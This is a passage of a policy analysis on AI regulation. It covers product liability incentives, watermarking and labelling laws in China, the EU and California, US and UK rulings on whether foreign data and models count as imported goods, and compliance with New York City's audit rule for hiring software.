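The idea that liability makes companies choose safer models is plausible, especially where the developer is abroad and the seller can't pass the loss back, but nobody has yet measured the effect for AI. The Bologna company's choice shows what it depends on. Say that a safer model would cost €60,000 a year more than Qwen and would prevent two fires, each causing €50,000 of damage. If a share p of victims win compensation, the company gains by switching only if

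p × 2 × €50,000 > €60,000

so p must exceed 60%. If proof is so hard that only 30% succeed, switching would save the company only €30,000 in compensation, so it keeps Qwen unless it fears for its reputation. The new presumptions matter because they raise p. They probably raise it most for visible malfunctions like a fire, and least for an illness that might have got worse anyway.

As a third option, the company could fit a thermostat that limits the temperature whatever the model does, which might cost a few euros per oven and prevent the same fires. Liability for the finished product leaves that choice to the manufacturer, whereas the American proposal to make hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches would cover only some models. But this liability gives the company no reason to avoid a model that discriminates, because the Directive doesn't make it pay for discrimination.

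Small claims are a second weakness. If a faulty assistant deletes family photos that cost €80 to recover, few owners will go to court, even if 20,000 of them have lost €1.6 million in total. Consumer groups can sue on their behalf. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, expects collective actions and outside funding of lawsuits to make claims easier, and Covington (2025) also expects more claims. But both advise or represent companies that have reason to prepare for the worst. Funders will also mostly choose cases large enough to repay them.

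The objection about thinly capitalised sellers is harder to answer. A start-up with €25,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so it would never spend €60,000 to avoid a lawsuit, however likely the victim was to win. An importer or component maker may still be able to pay, but the Dublin company's victims might have neither to sue if Z.ai's free release was non-commercial. The Directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent sellers. Compulsory insurance for products that can injure people would do more, because insurers would have a reason to ask which model a start-up uses and how the company tested it before agreeing to provide cover.

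## Labelling rules for AI-generated content in China, the EU and California

China, the EU and California require AI-generated videos to be labelled. This addresses a gap in the EU's product liability rules, which offer little help to a voter misled by a faked video of a candidate because a false belief is neither an injury nor damaged property. Labelling rules apply whichever model made the video, but they depend on somebody adding the label, which is hard to ensure when the model runs on a private computer.

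### Visible labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a caption such as "AI-generated" on or beside the content. Anyone can read it, and anyone can crop it out.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the time a photograph was taken. The leading standard for recording a file's origin in metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. An image generator that follows the standard writes a record of its name and the date, calculates a hash of the picture, and signs the record and hash with a secret key. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recalculates the hash. If somebody has changed the picture without adding a new signed entry, the two hashes differ.

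The signature exposes tampering but does not stop anyone from deleting the whole record, as TechInformed notes. A screenshot also leaves it behind.

A watermark changes the content itself, by amounts too small for people to notice. An image generator can shift the colour of many pixels in a pattern that a detector recognises, and the pattern can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. A watermark can also hold an identifier that links to a copy of the signed record on a server, so software can recover the record if somebody deletes it from the file.

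### Detecting a watermark in text

A text watermark works through the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a well-known method in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words to detect the watermark.

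A writer who has never seen the key will use green words about half the time. In 200 words that gives 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a marked text of 200 words contains 140. That is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, and only about one in 130 million unmarked texts would reach it.

Editing weakens the signal. Replacing a word spoils the count for that word and for the next one, because the next word's split depended on the original word. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the counts still carry the watermark, and the green share falls to about 61%.

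| Text | Expected green words | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 marked words | 14 | 1 in 17 |
| 200 marked words | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| 200 marked words, a quarter replaced | 122 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000 marked words, a quarter replaced | 612 | Less than 1 in a trillion |

A platform that flagged every text as unusual as the edited 200-word one would wrongly flag about 1,200 of every million human-written posts of that length. With a much stricter threshold, it would miss the edited text. Watermarks therefore suit long documents far better than product reviews or comments. California's law does not cover text.

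### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them alongside a mandatory technical standard. A company that offers AI generation to the public must put a visible label on content that could mislead people. The text of an image label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. The company must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata containing the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

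Platforms must check for these labels. If a platform finds a hidden label in an uploaded video, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares AI use, it describes the video as possibly AI-generated. If it only detects signs of AI generation, it describes the video as suspected of being AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and check how it labels that content.

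Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. A user can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

The measures set no fines of their own. Authorities rely on existing laws, which let them issue warnings, order corrections, suspend services and in some cases impose fines. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures do not measure how much unlabelled content the platforms missed.

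### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of real people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

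According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the 2026 amendment to the Act gave one extension under Article 50, which allowed systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers had no extension. The December date has now passed, so the marking duty covers both old and new systems.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on how to comply with the EU's labelling rules. It contains four commitments for providers, four for deployers and a set of EU icons (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Providers that sign agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Using a watermark as well as metadata makes sense because the watermark survives a screenshot,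 which removes the metadata. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood warns that they may face closer scrutiny.

A provider must also ensure that people who encounter the content can detect the mark. It can rely on the underlying model's marks but must still show that its own system complies, as the law firm William Fry points out. An integrator that builds an image tool on an open-weight model therefore can't blame the model's developer if the marks are missing. De Gregorio (2025) argued for this arrangement in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, because users can often remove or bypass a watermark in a model they have downloaded.

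Failing to mark content carries the same maximum fine as breaching the high-risk duties, on the figures that Faegre Drinker gives.

### California

The California AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which amended the Act with immediate effect. The Act had covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

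The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file the system creates or substantially alters, "to the extent it is technically feasible". The disclosure must identify the provider, the system, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures, or direct users to someone else's.

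SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, was concerned that visible labels lead people to assume that all unlabelled content is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

The Act also requires a provider that licenses its system to tell the licensee about the Act's duties. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general.

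This requires very little of a developer who publishes weights. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees and rarely knows who has downloaded its model. An Apache licence is still a licence, so the technology blog The Build went too far when it argued in August that someone publishing under a permissive licence has no licensees "in the relevant sense". But a line about the Act in the download notes would probably be enough to comply.

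AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the California AI Transparency Act, also covers websites that offer model weights or source code for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not "knowingly make available" a system that does not add the required disclosures (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). Hugging Face is the obvious target, but the rule also applies to small sites. A user threshold originally limited the duty to models from perhaps a dozen companies, by The Build's estimate, but SB 1000 has extended it to models from any developer. Alibaba can ignore California's demands about its open-weight image models much more easily than Hugging Face can.

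The Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and no developer can guarantee that once people have the weights. The Build concludes that either the words about technical feasibility excuse open-weight developers or publishing such models is illegal in California. A court could also read the Act as requiring developers to supply the model with marking switched on, but not to make the marking irremovable. That seems the most sensible reading, because developers could comply with it. Until a court rules, hosts may refuse models whose developers won't confirm that they comply.

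Under the current version of the law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large online platforms must also detect provenance data and show it to users from 1 January 2027, and must not knowingly strip it. These platforms are social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. They can ignore marks that do not follow a widely adopted standard. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed a disclosure in photographs and recordings by default.

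Violations cost $5,000 each, and for providers, large platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation. A student who left an unmarked image generator online for a year could in theory owe $1.8 million. The daily rule does not mention hosts, so Hugging Face might owe $5,000 for each unmarked model, however long it stayed up.

In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), the chairs of the working group behind the EU code's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's. The developer of an image generator can probably use one marking system for both, but a chatbot developer has to mark text in the EU and not in California.

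### An open-weight model on a private computer

| | Who is bound | Someone running an open-weight model at home | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Public AI services, platforms, app stores, and users who post | No duty to label private output, but must declare it when posting | Warnings, suspension or fines under other laws |
| EU | Providers and deployers | No duty for purely personal use | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
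| California | Producers of public systems and their licensees; hosts and large platforms from 2027; device makers from 2028 | No duty, unless a provider notifies them as a licensee | $5,000 per violation, counted daily for most |

Tse and colleagues explain that a hosted service can add marks as it generates content, whereas people running an open-weight model at home can skip that step and remove marks built into the weights. Users can also remove them by accident. In 2025 Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested watermarks built into open-weight language models and found that none reliably survived the ordinary changes users make to models.

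The EU exempts personal use from its labelling rules, but under the May draft of the Commission's guidelines, a faked video of a mayor stops being personal once its maker posts it publicly (Ravinote, 2026). An advertising agency in Lyon that makes deepfakes on its own computer is a deployer and must label them, whether or not the model marks them.

California's Transparency Act would not cover that agency, but another new law, SB 1050, might. It requires a clear disclosure in advertisements that prominently feature an AI-generated performer, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). This duty applies to the advertisement, wherever the model ran.

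### How many generators and platforms keep the marks

Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before the European duties applied. They found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. Large developers with their own models can add marks fairly easily, but many image apps are simple products built on someone else's model, and their makers may not have considered marking.

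Platforms also lose the marks on AI-generated content. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials, the C2PA record, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in its description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five large platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. Platforms were acting voluntarily in these tests, so they may do better in California from January, when they must display the provenance data.

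The marks themselves cope better with some changes than with others:

- **Images.** In 2025 researchers at Meta published a method that recovers a 32-bit message from a tenth of a picture's area, with less than one bit wrong on average. Deliberate attacks are much harder to resist. Two researchers at the University of Waterloo reduced detection of even the sturdiest marks they tested to 43% the same year.
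- **Audio.** A 2025 comparison of nine watermarking methods found that none withstood every distortion in the test. Another benchmark that year found that compression by neural networks, which newer audio software uses to shrink files, caused the most trouble.
- **Text.** Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in 2023 that after people had paraphrased a marked text, a detector needed about 800 words or word pieces on average to identify it with confidence.

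The California committee's analysis likewise warns that some marks do not survive file compression or conversion. Compression is a serious problem for a labelling law because platforms routinely compress uploads and can accidentally remove an honest creator's mark.

### Whether only the honest will label

The main objection to these laws is that fraudsters will not label their fakes. This is plainly true of fraudsters who run a model at home, and partial labelling can even help them by making unlabelled content look more trustworthy.

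Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of them, about the rate Indicator found. Then 140 of the 940 unlabelled pictures, or 15%, are AI-generated. The share among all pictures is 20%, so a viewer learns very little from a missing label. If the platform labelled 90%, only 20 of the 820 unlabelled pictures, or 2.4%, would be AI-generated. Viewers could then reasonably trust most unlabelled pictures, but those 20 would probably include many whose makers had worked hardest to deceive viewers.

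Supporters reply that platforms and advertisers can ask for proof of origin when content has no label. California's camera rule prepares for this. The Assembly committee describes it as part of a plan to label fake content as fake and much real content as real. If enough photographs were signed, people would question unsigned ones.

Checking content works best where a business already has a contract with the person supplying it and a reason to check. An advertising network knows who is paying it and can refuse an advertisement until the advertiser produces signed camera files or the actors' contracts. An insurer can ask a policyholder to photograph a damaged car through its own app. Checking costs little compared with the sums involved, and a dishonest customer who fails the check loses the sale or the claim.

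Device signatures are a poor way for the public to prove that content is not AI-generated. California's rule covers only devices that manufacturers first produce for sale there from 2028, so most phones in use will lack signatures for years. A person filming police violence may have good reasons not to record which device she used. A phone also cannot prove that a person wrote a text. If platforms demanded such proof from everyone, they would mostly shut out honest people with old equipment.

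Proof of origin can be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its C2PA signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that did not qualify. A forger can also add an AI mark to a genuine video to discredit it. China forbids forged labels, but California's Act mostly binds companies and has no penalty aimed at users who add false ones.

None of the three laws requires proof of origin for unlabelled content. A legislature could start with paid advertising, where fake celebrities promote investment scams, and require platforms to check an ad's origin before accepting payment. Regulators could enforce this against the platform, which has an address and a bank account, even if the scammer used a downloaded model in another country. The rule would not cover political fakes that supporters share for free.

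## Whether outputs made abroad count as imported goods

A fake advertisement made abroad usually enters the United States as data, so no customs officer sees it. Customs can refuse physical goods because of how they were made, as it does with goods made by forced labour. If the law treated information as goods, the same power could cover the text, designs and scores that a forbidden model produces in another country. Three American court decisions and one British one show how far present law goes.

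### Railway wheels and stolen secrets

The US International Trade Commission hears companies' complaints about unfair imports under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. A complainant must prove that someone imported an article, that the import involved a legal wrong such as patent infringement, and, in most cases, that an American industry depends on the right at issue. The Commission can then tell customs to keep the article out, or order a company to stop selling it. Disobeying an order to stop selling can cost $100,000 or twice the goods' value per day, whichever is greater. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, note that one imported article is enough for a complaint and that a case typically takes 16 months.

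In *TianRui Group Co. Ltd. v. International Trade Commission* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Commission's decisions, had to decide whether the Commission could block imports when the wrongdoing took place entirely abroad. Amsted Industries, an Illinois company, owned a secret process for casting steel railway wheels and had licensed it to a Chinese firm. TianRui, a Chinese competitor, hired nine of the licensee's employees, learned the process from them, and began exporting wheels to the United States. TianRui argued that American law did not govern what people did in Chinese factories.

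The judges upheld the import ban by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Congress had aimed Section 337 at importation, which always involves events in another country, so the Commission could examine conduct in China as far as necessary to protect American industry. They also found no conflict with Chinese law, which prohibits the theft of trade secrets too. Amsted no longer used the stolen process, but Crowell & Moring's *The ITC Can Play A Critical Role* explains that this did not matter because TianRui's wheels still competed with the wheels Amsted made by a newer method.

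Judge Kimberly Moore dissented. Yang and Yoches summarise her criticism as an objection to policing a foreign company's conduct outside American borders. But the majority had not punished TianRui for what it did in China, and the company could still sell its wheels outside the United States. By the same reasoning, an AI rule could attach a condition to entry without claiming authority over a foreign laboratory, provided there was a physical product to stop at the border.

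### Digital teeth from Pakistan

No physical object was imported in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015). ClearCorrect makes clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth in stages. Its American staff scanned a model of a patient's teeth and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan, which worked out the position of each tooth at every stage and sent back a digital model for each stage. The American company then 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners over them. Align Technology, which makes the rival Invisalign aligners, complained that this infringed its patents.

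The Commission decided in 2014 that the digital models were "articles" and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them, though it suspended the order during the appeal. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision by two votes to one, holding that "articles" means "material things". Almost all the dictionaries it consulted, old and new, defined the word that way. The rest of the statute also made little sense for data, because customs cannot seize a transmission or turn it back at a port. The only remedy in the original law was to keep goods out, so the Commission's reading implied that Congress had covered a class of imports without providing any way to stop them.

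The majority also found that the Commission had misquoted its best evidence, a 1922 Senate report. The report described the law as broad enough to prevent every unfair practice "in the importation of goods", and the Commission had left out those last words. Judge Kathleen O'Malley added that if Congress had wanted a trade agency to regulate the internet, it would have said so expressly. Congress had last made a major amendment to Section 337 in 1988, a year before the World Wide Web was invented. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that the law should protect American industry against new forms of infringement as it had against old ones.

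Under the ruling, whether data counts as an imported good depends on how it is delivered. The judges pointed out that ClearCorrect's data had not arrived on a compact disk or thumb drive. Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit panel decision 2-1 reverses U.S. International Trade Commission determination* (2015) warned that companies could escape the Commission by separating data from physical objects and sending it electronically. This is easy for AI, since even Kimi K3 downloads in a little over six hours on a one-gigabit connection.

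The Supreme Court has since overruled the doctrine that made courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Fues and Garg doubt that this helps the Commission, which lost even while the doctrine was in force. Align could still sue ClearCorrect in an ordinary court. The Commission had found that the American company itself infringed some of the patents by making aligners in the United States, and a court could rule on that infringement without deciding whether the data were goods.

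### Whether the Commission could exclude Kimi K3

Under the ClearCorrect ruling, the Commission has no power over weights that people download or answers that Moonshot's servers send from China, which are the usual ways a Chinese model reaches American users. Just Security's suggestion that American developers take distillation complaints to the Commission wrongly assumes that the agency is "fully empowered" to keep infringing items out in these cases.

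The Commission does have power over a laptop or server imported with K3 on its drive. Anthropic would still have to prove a legal wrong, and the Commission may not be able to act on ordinary distillation. American copyright requires a human author, so Anthropic probably owns no copyright in Claude's answers. Copyright in the works used to train a model may not help either. Fues and Garg give the example of an imported guitar amplifier with AI trained on hundreds of songs. A federal judge in California ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was fair use, so they expect a complaint would succeed only if the amplifier reproduced the songs. Anthropic's best claim would be that Moonshot had stolen trade secrets, such as Claude's hidden reasoning.

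The Commission can severely penalize companies that withhold evidence. In 2021 it barred the Korean company SK Innovation's electric-car batteries for ten years, with some exceptions, after finding that SK had destroyed documents relevant to a rival's trade-secret claim. Moonshot would similarly have to hand over its training records or lose by default. But losing would hurt Moonshot less, because it ships few goods to the United States, while SK had a battery factory in Georgia to protect. An ordinary exclusion order also covers only the products of the companies named in the case, so Anthropic would have to name each foreign manufacturer that put K3 in its machines.

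### Drugs that Bayer found by screening

Many of the most valuable outputs will be designs, and there is a similar case in patent law. Housey Pharmaceuticals held American patents on a method of testing whether a substance blocks or activates a particular protein, which helps researchers find new drugs. It accused Bayer of using the method abroad and bringing the results to the United States. American law makes it an infringement to import a product "made by" a patented process, even if the manufacturer used the process abroad.

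In *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharms., Inc.* (2003), Housey argued that Bayer's research results, and any drug Bayer found with them, were products made with its patented test. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that information is not manufactured, and that if it counted as a product, a scientist who knew the results might infringe the patent merely by entering the country. The drug was a physical product, but Bayer made it by chemical synthesis, and the patented test had only identified which substance to make. The judges added that Congress was better placed to extend the law to the products of thought.

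FindLaw's *Research Method Patents* discusses the ruling as a possible territorial loophole, and AI makes that loophole much wider. If an American company patents a way of designing proteins with a model, a rival can run the same method in Singapore, email the best design to New Jersey and manufacture it there without infringing the method patent.

The Commission's own rule on patented processes has slightly broader wording. According to Klarquist's *Sec. 271(g) Infringement*, it covers articles "made, produced, processed, or mined under, or by means of" a patented process. The judges in the Bayer case acknowledged that this might reach further than the rule before them, but saw nothing in it that covered information. A complainant could still argue that a company produces a drug "by means of" the method used to discover it, but that is a stretch because the method is not used to manufacture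 the drug.

### Stable Diffusion in Britain

British copyright law starts from a position more favourable to treating data as imports. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI for using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It relied instead on the rule on "secondary" infringement, which forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying.

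In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court dismissed the claim on 4 November 2025, though Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted much of Getty's argument. She held that an article need not be a physical object. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also treated downloading the weights in Britain as importation. Had the model been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it.

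Getty lost because the judge found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of its photographs. Training had adjusted the weights in response to the photographs, but the final weights did "not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Stability had copied photographs on computers abroad during training, but those copies never came to Britain.

Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, contrasts this with a Munich court's ruling a week later, which found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and therefore contained copies of them. The two courts applied different laws to different facts, but a British claimant who could show that a model had memorised particular pictures would have a much better case than Getty's.

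The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying its claim had "a real prospect of success", according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Getty argues that the statutory test is only whether making the article would have infringed copyright, not whether the article contains a copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

If Getty wins, a training process that would be unlawful in Britain could make a model unlawful to import wherever it was trained, much as the stolen process did for TianRui's wheels. But Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that weights reach Britain only when users download them. Stability could keep selling access to a version that runs on foreign servers. Developers who publish weights would therefore face a legal risk that competitors who run their models abroad avoid, even if both had trained on the same pictures.

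### A drug, a film scene and a robot arm

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen steals an American developer's secret training methods and uses them to build a model, and a court publicly confirms the theft. A drug company in Basel then uses the model to design a molecule, a studio in Seoul uses it to generate a film scene, and an engineering firm in Osaka uses it to design a robot arm. All three know about the ruling and sell to American customers.

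| What arrives in the United States | Could the Commission stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule's formula, by email | No | It is data |
| Pills containing the molecule | Very unlikely | The stolen secret concerns training models, not making pills |
| The film scene, by upload | No | It is data |
| The film scene, on a hard drive | Only if it copies someone's protected work | The drive is an article, but using the model does not make the scene an infringing copy |
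| A robot arm designed with the model | Doubtful | The arm is an article, but the theft contributed to it only indirectly |
| A robot arm with the model on its chip | Probably | The article contains what the thieves made |

A trade-secret claim against the pills also fails because the complainant must show that the imports harm or threaten an American industry. TianRui's wheels competed directly with Amsted's, but the Basel company's pills take no customers from an AI developer. The robot arm with the model on its chip might, if the developer also licenses models to robot makers.

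The Osaka firm could try shipping the arm without the model and telling customers to download it, but patent law limits this workaround. In *Suprema v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit let the Commission act against fingerprint scanners that infringed a patent only after an American company added software, because the foreign manufacturer had encouraged the infringement. Nobody imported that software, so Fues and Garg think the ClearCorrect ruling would not protect a manufacturer that helped its American dealers install infringing software on its devices. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to stolen secrets or to software that customers download from abroad.

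Present law can therefore stop a machine that carries the model, but it can seldom stop what someone designs with it. The Basel company could sell its formula for $500 million, and customs would have nothing to inspect. This analysis also assumes that the model was stolen. If the government had instead banned the model as dangerous, the Commission would have no obvious ground for acting even against the robot arm, because Section 337 deals with unfair competition.

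### What Congress would have to change

Congress would first have to define "articles" to include electronic transmissions. The Online Protection and Enforcement of Digital Trade Act, a 2011 bill that never passed, would have given the Commission power over digital imports. It targeted foreign piracy websites, and because no port could stop them, it relied on orders to payment companies and advertising networks to stop doing business with the sites. The same method would work against the sale of the Basel formula, which involves a payment, but not against a free download.

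The words "made by" would also have to cover products that a model only designed. Without a limit, the wording could cover a car whose designer once asked the model about a door hinge. The "substantial or essential" test from the law against Huawei equipment would cover a molecule the model designed but not the car.

Proving a case would be harder for an output than for a model, because a laboratory can compare two sets of weights but a molecule carries no sign of which model proposed it. American buyers would have to collect records from the designer, as importers do under the forced-labour ban, and a dishonest designer could name a different model. The Commission could not check much of this itself. It completes about 60 patent investigations a year, according to WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*.

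Congress could get most of the benefit without classifying outputs as goods. The EU's AI Act applies to some foreign systems because people use their output in Europe. American law could require a company that buys design work abroad to find out which model the designer used. This duty would fall on a known buyer with a contract, so nobody would have to search internet traffic for forbidden data.

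### Free speech and trade law

A ban on importing a film scene would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a ban on Chinese models, because films are plainly speech, whatever tool the studio used. Congress could avoid most of this problem by exempting films, books and news, and covering only functional outputs such as design files and credit scores. Some challenges would remain, because functional files are also information. Copyright law would still protect a studio whose characters a scene copied.

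In 1989 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, found that Section 337 treated foreign goods worse than American ones in patent cases. Congress amended the law in 1994. A ban on foreign outputs would face the same complaint if American companies could still use the banned model at home. A ban that applied equally to foreign and domestic outputs would be easier to defend. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges accepted an American ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles, after the United States had corrected the discriminatory way it applied an earlier version.

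Retaliation may matter more than a WTO ruling, because the WTO has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019 and a losing country can stall a case by appealing. China repeated its threat of countermeasures over distillation in September 2026, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). WTO members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service, and the United States sells far more software, films and online services abroad than it buys. If Washington declared that data are goods, other governments could copy the definition and cite it when they taxed American downloads or stopped them at the border.

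## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to choose among applicants, regardless of who made the tools. It is one of the few rules on the commercial use of AI for which anyone has tried to measure compliance.

### What an employer has to do

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. These duties apply if the job is at least partly in a New York City office, or is fully remote but associated with one.

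The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Under its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a software vendor may commission the audit, but the employer is responsible if nobody does. Most employers lease these tools, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), so the company responsible for the audit usually did not build the software. An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, helped develop the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

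Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Employers can give notice in the job advertisement, by email or on their careers page. They don't have to offer another method of assessment unless a different law requires it, for example because of a disability. Some lawyers describe a right to opt out, but opting out may therefore mean not applying.

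The duties cover only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can, without an audit, use software to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply, although a biased search would exclude people who never learn of the vacancy.

### The impact ratio

The auditor compares how the tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

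impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for a bank.

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 150 | 66 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.72 |

Comparing all women with all men gives a ratio of 0.87, and comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants gives 0.84. The low figure for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race.

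Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The bank must publish the 0.72 ratio but can keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity if the employer interviews only the top few. For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with one centred a fifth of a standard deviation below the other. The lower group's rate of scoring above the median would be 0.85 times the higher group's, which looks acceptable, but its rate of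 reaching the top 5% of applicants would be about 0.66 times the higher group's.

Auditors need only the tool's results and the applicants' self-reported race and sex. They normally use records of real applicants, which several employers can pool. They are not allowed to guess anyone's race from a name, but they can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The calculation does not require the model's weights, so it works for a secret or foreign model as well as for an open one.

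### "Substantially assist or replace"

The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on human judgment or other evidence.

This makes coverage depend on the employer's internal procedure. The law applies to a retailer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and experience and an interview 30% each, but not to a competitor that buys the same software and weights all three equally. The score could still decide most of the competitor's outcomes, because interviewers often rate everyone about the same while the software's scores vary widely. An applicant can't see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge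 the employer's view that it is exempt.

General-purpose assistants make it harder to tell what the rule covers. A ranking is a simplified output, but a recruiter who asks for a paragraph about each applicant can argue that the paragraphs are not, even if they describe some groups more favorably than others.

### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings. Eighteen employers (5%) had published an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had done both.

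Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers sent by email.

The bigger difficulty is that an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no hiring software, or may have decided that its software is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York City had published 14 audits. What that implies depends on a number nobody knows:

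| Share of the 267 using a covered tool | Employers with a duty | Compliance if all 14 audits came from them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Stopping is a lawful way to avoid the audit, but it protects New York applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer.

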